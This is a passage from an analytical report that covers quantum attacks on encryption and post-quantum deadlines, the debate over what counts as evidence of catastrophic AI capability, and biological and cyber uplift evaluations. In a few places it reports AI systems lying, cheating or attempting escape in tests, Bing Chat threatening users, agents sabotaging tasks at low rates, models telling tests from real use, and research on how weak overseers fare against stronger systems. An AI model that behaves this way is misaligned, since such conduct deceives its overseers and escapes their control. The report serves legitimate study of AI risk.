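The smallest numbers depend on the most demanding hardware. Londe's estimate requires each qubit to go about 100 years without a bit flip, an error that swaps 0 and 1. With one flip an hour, the number of qubits needed roughly doubles, to 45,000. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), by a group led by Google researchers, objects that the connections in the Pinnacle design are harder to build than any yet shown in superconducting chips, and that its error-correcting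 codes had not been extensively simulated. It suggests that a larger machine with simpler connections might be easier to make. That judgment is reasonable, but Google builds machines of the simpler kind and may be inclined to favor them.

A qubit count is the number of qubits the best known method needs on a given kind of hardware, whereas critical mass is a property of the material. New methods can lower the count, and a mistake in the analysis or a failed hardware assumption would raise it.

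Existing quantum computers are still far too small. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) put the largest in mid-2026 at roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and Gidney's design would need about 800 times as many. Experimenters had produced up to 96 logical qubits, and his design uses about 1,400. The gap is larger than these counts suggest, because his design also needs each logical qubit to fail only about once in 10¹⁵ rounds of error correction.

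### Publishing the cost without the method

Shor's algorithm can also break elliptic-curve cryptography, which Bitcoin and many other systems use. It is an easier target than RSA because its keys are shorter. Babbush and colleagues estimated that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could break a common 256-bit version in minutes.

They did not publish the quantum circuits behind this estimate. They argued that detailed designs could now help attackers, but that people who overestimated the computing resources needed for an attack might wait too long to prepare. So they released a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing why. It let anyone check that the researchers had a circuit of the stated size that performed the most resource-intensive step correctly on 9,000 random test inputs.

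Gregory Breit had nothing like Google's proof when he held back fission papers in 1940. But the proof did not cover the assumptions about hardware, which readers still had to judge. Google's secrecy may also have gained little time. By June 2026 other researchers had openly published a construction that needed comparable resources, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*.

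### Replacing encryption before the machine exists

An attacker can record encrypted data today, store it and read it once a quantum computer can break the encryption. Replacing the encryption later will not protect anything already copied. The first such machine might not be public, since an intelligence agency that built one would have good reason to keep it secret.

The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the encryption, and z the years until a machine can break it. If x + y is greater than z, some data will be exposed. Suppose a hospital finishes replacing its encryption in 2035 and its records must stay private for 20 years. The last records encrypted the old way must stay secret until 2055, so someone who expects the machine in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2050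 should both want the hospital to start now.

The value of y is large. *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that earlier changes of cryptographic method took 10 to 20 years because software libraries, security hardware and digital certificates all had to support the new method.

US policy had set 2035 as the target for federal systems, but in June 2026 President Trump brought the date forward for the most sensitive ones. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) requires those systems to use the new methods for establishing encryption keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. The earlier deadline for keys makes sense because an attacker can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them once the machine exists, but cannot forge a signature until then.

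NIST's final timetable, published that October, applies more widely. It deprecates the vulnerable methods after 2030 and disallows them after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). NIST's 2024 draft had the same dates. Canada, Australia, Japan and Britain have set milestones between 2028 and 2030 for critical government systems, and Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare aim to finish by 2029, as Coker (2026) reports in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*.

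Setting dates has been easier than preparing to meet them. EconoTimes reports that US government auditors checked 24 agencies for three preparatory practices and found that none had fully addressed all three.

The replacement methods might also be breakable. They rely on mathematical problems with no known efficient solution on ordinary or quantum computers, but nobody has proved that one can't exist. In 2022 two researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a method that NIST was still considering. NIST therefore allows agencies to combine an old method with a new one for particularly sensitive systems, though this takes more computing power.

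### How soon?

Microsoft has warned that a machine able to break current encryption could appear within five years, according to Coker. The cryptographer Adam Back has put the threat 20 to 40 years away, EconoTimes reported. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, promised error-corrected quantum computing during the current administration, in remarks quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Trump signs 2 orders to prepare the US for a quantum future* (2026). But Wright meant a machine useful for science, which could be much smaller than one that breaks RSA-2048.

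Gidney's estimate did much to make the threat look closer, but he did not expect a large enough machine by 2030. He still supported NIST's dates, writing, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow". Back's forecast also leaves a reason to act, because a machine built in 2046, at the early end of his range, could expose a record encrypted today that should stay secret for 30 years.

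## 2017 to 2026: the dispute over what evidence of catastrophic AI capability would look like

Cryptographers disagree by decades about when a quantum computer will break RSA-2048, but they agree on what the machine would have to do. AI researchers have no shared description of a catastrophic capability, and they disagree about what would count as evidence of one and who should have to produce it.

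### The fire alarm argument

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no event would bring people to agree about the danger while they still had time to act. He used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system that can do the full range of mental work that people do.

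The title of Yudkowsky's 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" refers to a 1968 psychology experiment in which students filled in questionnaires while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10 per cent of the time. When three students sat together, nobody reported it in five of the eight groups. Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish and took each other's calm as reassurance. A ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so they can leave without embarrassment. Yudkowsky predicted that nothing short of AGI itself would serve as such an alarm for AI.

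One of his reasons was that people can always explain a milestone away. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned mostly that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. He also argued that researchers judge how far away AGI is by how hard their own work feels, and work at the frontier always feels hard.

After a conference panel agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked the panellists to name the least impressive thing they were confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One answer was a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other was a score of 80 to 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then between 50 and 60 per cent, and within months a paper reported up to 70. The silence suggests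 that the panel's confidence about the distant future did not come from a worked-out forecast, though someone might still have been able to make one.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the site, lists AI systems that had lied, cheated or tried to escape in tests. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that the world responded with indifference, and argue that a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would not destroy a tenth of the planet. The MAUD Committee could not stage a small explosion in 1941 either, but physicists reached a verdict because they could measure the quantities that determined the critical mass. Nobody has yet identified such quantities for AI.

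### What Fermi, Rutherford and Wright had said

Yudkowsky relied partly on history. He wrote that in 1939, three years before running a chain reaction, Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent sure that uranium could not sustain one. This restates Leo Szilard's recollection, many years later, that Fermi had put the chance of a chain reaction at ten per cent. If Szilard remembered correctly, Fermi gave the figure before anyone had counted the neutrons from fission.

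Fermi, Frédéric Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer all independently recognised the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week, according to Ord. By March 1939 Fermi was telling the US Navy that an explosive might be achievable. His opinion changed quickly as measurements came in, and for a while it changed too far. That spring he and Szilard wrongly believed they had shown that uranium and water would sustain a reaction.

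In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares also write that Fermi remained a sceptic almost until the first reactor ran. That is hard to reconcile with the test pile of July 1942, which gave a multiplication factor above 1 nearly five months before the reactor ran. They treat Fermi's ten per cent estimate as a mistake because chain reactions turned out to be possible, but things with a ten per cent chance sometimes happen. Fermi also had a physical reason for doubt, since nobody knew how many neutrons fission released.

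Yudkowsky's other examples vary in reliability. He cited from memory a 1940 statement by Fermi that net power from fission was fifty years away, but admitted that he had not kept the source, so the claim should not count as evidence. He also cited Ernest Rutherford as dismissing energy from fission in 1933, five years before fission was discovered. Rutherford was dismissing reactions driven by accelerators, and his argument about those was sound. Wilbur Wright did say that in 1901 he had expected powered flight to take another fifty years, but he said this in a speech seven years later.

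Werner Heisenberg would have been a better example for Yudkowsky, because he knew nothing of the American measurements and at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. The nuclear record supports Yudkowsky's claim that people outside the leading project may see nothing coming, but it gives much less support to his claim that insiders will be surprised too.

The record also gives reason to doubt that early agreement will bring restraint. Years before the first test, British and American officials accepted that an atomic bomb was feasible, and this led them to build one.

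### Alarms that people build

Katja Grace (2021), who had earlier studied Szilard's attempts at secrecy, agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but doubted that even fires have the kind of alarm he described. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with unconcerned actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. Grace thinks people usually respond to danger through a gradual exchange, in which one person mentions a smell, another goes to look, and concern rises or falls with what they find.

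In one of her examples, a small group of scientists were the first to worry about the ozone layer and investigate. The US National Academy of Sciences published a supportive report in 1976, and national bans on the chemicals responsible followed. Concern about recombinant DNA also began with a few people and spread despite opposition. Even Hiroshima did not produce immediate agreement about what to do, since Japan had still not surrendered three days later.

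Grace suspected that fear of looking frightened makes people too slow to act, and she was not sure that the gradual process would be good enough for AI. But she pointed out that the experiment had no real fire, so the groups that stayed put were, strictly speaking, right.

Her most useful observation is that people build fire alarms. Somebody decides in advance how much smoke should set one off, when the decision doesn't make them look scared. AI developers have since tried something similar with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they say they will apply stronger safeguards. According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing such risks in 2025, mostly voluntary ones. But unlike designers of smoke detectors, who know how smoke relates to fire, AI developers have to guess how a test score relates to harm.

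Later events give both writers some support. Yudkowsky imagined sceptics still objecting, near the end, that no AI could hold a sensible conversation. AI systems now converse fluently, and experts disagree as much as ever about the danger. But concern has spread without any single alarm, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise Bengio's team.

### Who has to prove what

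The evidence dilemma is the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. Bengio and colleagues consider it most acute where scientific understanding is weakest. They find robust evidence that AI-generated media causes harm and that AI plays a role in cybersecurity vulnerabilities. To assess capabilities that systems may acquire later, researchers depend on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so they do not say how much evidence a government should require.

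In 2024 seventeen researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers commit themselves heavily. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a similar reason that year for vetoing SB 1047, an AI safety bill. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that policy should also help generate evidence, and that disagreement among experts could prompt governments to speed this up.

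*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warned that a high standard of evidence can make evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers study what they can easily measure. A clean record can also mislead, as the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful flights did before it exploded in 1986.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules now. They list fifteen aims for process rules, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

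They also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, and report that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that their 2024 article did not disclose. The undisclosed ties are a good reason to read that article carefully, but they don't make a high standard of evidence wrong. The distinction between the two kinds of rule is a stronger argument, and the history of the bomb supports it. American physicists measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons after the government had paid $6,000 for materials, long before it committed to building a bomb.

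Some process rules are harder to follow than others. Registering a model requires only paperwork, but a thorough outside assessment takes time and expert staff, and developers worry that its findings will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that policymakers would then be acting on evidence, as their opponents say they want. The two groups are closer than their language suggests, because both want governments to help produce evidence. They disagree mainly over how much governments can reasonably do before that evidence arrives.

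Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compared AI with electricity and expected its effects to unfold over decades, because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly. They favoured making society more resilient over imposing restrictions based on speculative probabilities. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They called AI transformative, expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and took seriously the prospect of automated AI research. They still argued that human and organisational change would determine the pace of AI's effects, and they called resilience the most neglected defence.

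Resilience is attractive because people can support it without agreeing about catastrophe. A hospital with better computer security is safer whether or not the next attacker uses AI. The argument about slow adoption is less reassuring, because a hospital has to retrain staff and change procedures before it benefits from AI, whereas a criminal may need only a capable model and some materials. Bengio and colleagues find it difficult to assess how much the need for materials still holds back people who want biological or chemical weapons.

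### Can anyone calculate the odds?

In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that companies calculate the probability of losing control of a highly advanced AI before they build it. He called this probability the "Compton constant", after the odds that Arthur Compton reportedly set for igniting the atmosphere.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected such estimates in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), writing in a passage quoted by Casper and colleagues, "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." A lack of past data cannot be decisive on its own, because the physicists who studied whether the atmosphere could ignite had none either. They did have a theory for deciding which quantities to compare, whereas a company estimating the chance of losing control of an AI has no accepted theory for this.

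Tegmark and three co-authors attempted part of the calculation in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), using games to estimate how well a weaker AI system could oversee a stronger one. When the stronger system was 400 points ahead on a chess-style rating scale, the estimated chance of successful oversight ranged from about 9 to 52 per cent, depending on the game. Nobody knows which of the games, if any, resembles supervising a real system, so a company could get a very different answer by choosing a different game. Tegmark's proposal might still be useful if companies had to publish their specific assumptions, because critics could then challenge them.

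### Measuring the disagreement

Surveys of experts can be very sensitive to wording. Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 AI researchers whose combined forecast gave machines a 50 per cent chance of being able to take over every occupation within 121 years. A random subset answered a nearly identical question about every task, and their figure was 44 years. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that the first group had already estimated dates for several easier occupations, and gave a later date for all occupations to stay consistent. Either way, the answers are a poor guide to when machines will be able to do all human work.

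*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to find out what would change their minds. The worried participants, all experts in the field, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong records, put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study.

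The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their opinions most. One of the best was whether evaluators would find AI systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. The groups were much closer about the next thousand years, with one giving AI a 30 per cent chance of severely harming humanity and the other 40 per cent, so they disagreed partly about how soon the harm would come.

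One test is unlikely to settle the matter. To go from 0.12 to 20 per cent, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it is not. If both groups accept a result that is ten times as likely if the danger is real, the sceptic's estimate rises to about 1.2 per cent and the worried expert's rises from 20 to about 71 per cent. The gap between them grows from about 20 to 70 percentage points, even though they agree on how strong the evidence is.

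*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk over the following five years. They rated severity only for risks within their own expertise.

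| Average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 | No additional AI safeguards | Practical, cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without additional safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks averaged at least 10 per cent, and even with them, all 24 averaged at least 5 per cent.

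These figures are easy to misread. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. An expert who expected a very expensive cyberattack could therefore have given the same answer as one who expected an engineered pandemic. In forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths, forecasters put the probability by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. People who specialise in a risk may also be the most alarmed by it.

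An average can hide disagreement. A figure of about 20 per cent could mean that every expert puts the chance at one in five, or that a fifth of them are nearly certain and the rest see almost no danger. When the participants chose their three greatest concerns, no risk appeared on more than 26.8 per cent of the lists. Saeri and colleagues describe their probabilities as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. The study is good evidence that many experts take catastrophic harm seriously, but their estimates are not a reliable guide to how likely it is.

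In "But experts don't all agree about the risks!", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat expert disagreement about AI risk as a sign of an immature field. Of the three researchers who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work behind modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn about superintelligence, while Yann LeCun dismisses the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where they think practically every scientist would have agreed that thermonuclear war risked catastrophe. The comparison is unfair because that agreement concerns the effects of using a weapon, and physicists in 1939 disagreed sharply about whether anyone could make one.

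Gaps in physicists' knowledge once gave people some protection from the atomic bomb, because nobody could build one without understanding how it worked. AI developers train systems whose inner workings they do not understand, so they could produce a dangerous capability before they agree that it is possible.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies develop much of it, and that software is hard to detect. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts and warnings and makes ambitious policies easier to discuss. Discovering that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a useful lesson.

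This is a reasonable defence of the analogy in policy, but the differences matter more for questions of evidence. The physicists' success in 1941 is a reason to trust predictions about AI only if AI researchers have similar ways of making them.

AI researchers have no compact theory like the one physicists had for fission, and no single quantity that worriers and sceptics both accept as decisive. A handful of measured constants determined whether a chain reaction in uranium would grow. The National Academy of Sciences committee could be unsure of the critical mass by a factor of fifty and still be right about the bomb, because it knew from theory which errors mattered. The harm from AI would also depend on attackers, defenders and institutions, whose behaviour is harder to predict than that of neutrons.

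AI researchers can experiment on working systems, whereas physicists in 1941 had no weak atomic bomb to test. Evaluators can give an AI system the same task a thousand times, change one condition and repeat the test, or let another group try it. These tests can provide more direct evidence about an existing system than the physicists had about the bomb before 1945. But the evidence is worse for a system that nobody has trained, because researchers cannot reliably calculate which abilities it will have.

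### What a system can do and what it tends to do

AI agents take actions of their own, so evaluators need to know both what an agent can do and what it will tend to do when it has the opportunity. The physicists had to judge only what a bomb could do, because a bomb does nothing until somebody uses it.

A system can have a worrying tendency without much capability. Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that Microsoft released in February 2023, sometimes threatened its users, but Casper and colleagues point out that it had no direct way to harm them. The reverse case is a model that has enough knowledge to help with a weapon but consistently refuses.

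Evaluators need different evidence for a capability than for a tendency. One success is enough to show that a system can do a task, while repeated failure may mean only that the testers did not get its best performance. A tendency is a rate, and it can change with the circumstances. If an agent sabotages one task in 10,000, evaluators who watch it do 1,000 tasks have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no sabotage. If customers then give it ten million tasks a day, it will sabotage about 1,000 of them.

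This is also why people disagree about the escape attempts that Yudkowsky and Soares list. The attempts occurred in a small share of runs in contrived laboratory scenarios, and the systems may have been playing a role. They show that a system can produce such behaviour, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

Which of the two kinds of evidence matters more depends on the danger. When people misuse AI, they supply the intention themselves, so the main questions are what the model can do and how easily they can get around its safeguards. A trained refusal is less reassuring in an open-weight model because users can download and alter the model, which makes its safeguards easier to remove.

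To escape human control, an AI system would need both the ability and a tendency to act in ways that led there. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. If a later system acquires those capabilities, developers will have to base their case for its safety on its tendencies, which are harder to measure when a system can tell a test from real use.

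## 2023 to 2026: tests of biological and cyber capability

Evaluators of misuse mainly want to know about uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. Nobody can measure uplift for biological weapons directly, because volunteers would have to try to make them. Researchers use safer substitutes. In rough order of increasing cost and realism, these are written questions about biology, comparisons between a model's answers and those of experts, trials in which people plan a project on paper, and trials in which people do harmless work in a real laboratory.

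### What each kind of test can establish

Knowledge questions are good for ruling a danger out, because a model that can't answer basic questions about viruses is unlikely to be much use to someone who wants to make one. A high score is harder to interpret, since the same facts may be in textbooks. Comparing models with experts is more informative if the questions cover problems that specialists normally solve from experience, because a novice with no specialist to ask could ask the model instead. But experts write these questions, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer.

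Paper trials can show whether novices get useful knowledge from an AI model. Researchers give one group the model and the internet, give another group only the internet, and have experts grade both groups' plans. A plan that gets a high grade may still fail in practice, because laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people pick up by watching and doing. Laboratory trials test that skill, but they usually leave out other things an attacker would need, such as a way to obtain materials.

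Researchers started with the cheaper tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes that most public studies with human participants had used paper tasks. The few laboratory studies had been small pilots or had run only briefly. In 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* described the existing research as nascent, often speculative, and limited in its methods and transparency.

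### Models that beat virologists

In April 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material. Virologists with internet access averaged about 22 per cent on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent and beat 94 per cent of the virologists.

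The questions were clearly hard, but the virologists' low scores are harder to interpret, because in a laboratory they could have asked a colleague or repeated the experiment. Later scores may also not be comparable. Of the full test's 279 questions, 172 require images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so a developer that uses only the text questions is reporting results for 107.

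Other tests gave similar results. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, found that these models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving practical problems.

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked experts in advance how such a result would change their estimates of risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI models gained certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

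Most of the experts did not expect a model to match the team until after 2030. The researchers found that o3 already had. The experts also thought that safeguards on AI models, together with compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, would bring the risk back down to about 0.4 per cent.

This was a good way to use experts, because they had to say what would worry them before they saw it. But they were badly wrong about the timing, which is a reason to be careful with their other numbers. The fivefold increase in risk was only their opinion about what a test score would mean for the world, and nobody had yet checked whether novices could use a high-scoring model to do laboratory work.

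### 153 novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested this in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

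The participants worked in the laboratory four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. Each worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the skills needed to produce a virus. The researchers told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Hong and colleagues registered their main measure of success, completing the three core tasks, before the trial began. Four people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five people without AI (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant.

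This null result is weak evidence that AI didn't help, because hardly anyone in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval puts the AI group's success rate between roughly a quarter of the internet group's and 2.6 times it.

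The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing outside the body), where about 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. The AI group also finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was statistically significant only among people who attended nearly every session.

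Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after the trial because so few people had completed the core tasks. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, since anyone who reached a late step had also passed the earlier ones. Still, the results make a modest benefit more likely than none.

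Models that beat virologists on a test may have helped novices so little because the participants did not know how to use them well. About 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model, and heavier users did no better at cell culture than lighter ones. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one core task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

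The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, was one of the trial's two funders. It had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication but no authority over the design. Its members had an interest in a reassuring result, although the registered plan and blind assessment left little room to influence it.

The age of the models is a bigger problem for anyone applying the result now. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got access to GPT-5 in August. By December 2026 most of these were at least a year and a half old. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that advanced AI could do, and noted that people were also likely to get better at using AI.

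### What forecasters made of the trial

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the trial with predictions that 77 people made before seeing its results. Superforecasters are people with strong records of accurate forecasting.

| Share of novices completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
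| Median forecast, 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all 77 (including 30 biosecurity experts) | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, even though they knew the work best. They may have forgotten how hard it was to learn, but Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and the differences between them noisy.

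The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent. After they learned the trial's results, 65 of them answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent. That change was small compared with the disagreement among forecasters in the first round, when the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a factor of 200.

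The institute's two surveys are hard to reconcile. In the earlier one, the median expert said the risk would be 1.5 per cent once models had certain abilities, and o3 soon had one of them. Yet the median in the later survey was still 0.3 per cent, even though it also counted outbreaks that were very costly but less deadly. The two surveys had different mixes of respondents, and o3 may not have had the other abilities. Experts may also have taken a high test score more seriously when it was hypothetical than when a model had achieved it.

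Respondents in the later survey also estimated what the risk would be if the trial were repeated with newer models. If 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, their median estimate would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. So they thought a fivefold improvement in real laboratory work would roughly double the risk, whereas the earlier group thought test scores and similar abilities would multiply it by five. Laboratory results are more direct evidence, so they should have raised the estimate by at least as much. Experts consider both kinds of evidence relevant, but their estimates are too inconsistent to be used to convert a test result into a probability of disaster.

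The respondents expected a repeat to find little. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7 per cent in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. But models had matched the virologists years earlier than forecasters expected.

### Safeguards for a danger nobody could rule out

Developers have to assess each model before releasing it, so they usually rely on the cheaper tests. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, meant to make the model harder to misuse and its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) harder to steal. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started preparing these protections before any of its models required them.

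The protections were for models that could substantially help people with a basic scientific education obtain or make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In its *System card* (2025), Anthropic said it could not rule out that Opus 4 could do this, but did not claim that it could. Its many tests included knowledge questions, paper trials and attempts by experts to draw out dangerous advice. In one paper trial, people with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. In a news report reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the model was better than earlier ones at advising novices.

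A month later, Opus 4 was one of the models in Active Site's laboratory trial, where AI made no measurable difference to the core tasks. This result does not show that Anthropic was wrong to act, because the trial used different tasks and could not rule out a doubling either. The precaution was also a small burden compared with the possible loss. But the safeguards do not prove that Opus 4 could help a novice make a weapon, because "unable to rule out" describes the limits of the tests as much as the abilities of the model.

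By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel ones. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having reached CB-1 and gave it the same protections. Treating a model as having reached a threshold lets the company apply the safeguards without having to establish that the model has the capability.

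The decisions about CB-2 have been harder. Anthropic releases its most capable models in two forms. Its *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 explains that Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block some biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos is the same model without those safeguards. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this a much less clear judgment than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards.

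In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. His doubt is reasonable, because Anthropic needs a lot of experts' time to test for CB-2, which means finding out whether a model can replace or greatly accelerate expert researchers, and models can improve a great deal in the time it takes to develop a new test. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, criticised Anthropic's dependence on such labour-intensive evaluations and called for tests by third parties. It found that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May.

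Anthropic has also changed the wording of CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new wording, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, but replacing the best specialists appears to be a higher bar than helping a team that already has some, and a model like Mythos 5 might have crossed the old threshold. Physics fixed the threshold for the first reactor at k = 1, so the physicists who built it could dispute only whether they had reached it.

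### Cyber: testing the capability itself

Evaluators can test a model's cyber capability without harming anyone by letting it attack a simulated network and seeing whether it gets in. This is much closer to a demonstration than anything biologists can safely do.

AISI also gives models shorter tasks in finding and using weaknesses in computer systems, and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. From this it calculates the length of task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would multiply by about 2.8 at the earlier rate and by about 5.9 at the revised one.

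AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two models released soon afterwards, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat even the faster trend. They completed nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so the test could no longer measure how good they were. The trend was never very precise, because AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more and had estimated rather than measured most of the human completion times. AISI also limited how much text a model could process on each task, so its figures understated what models could do.

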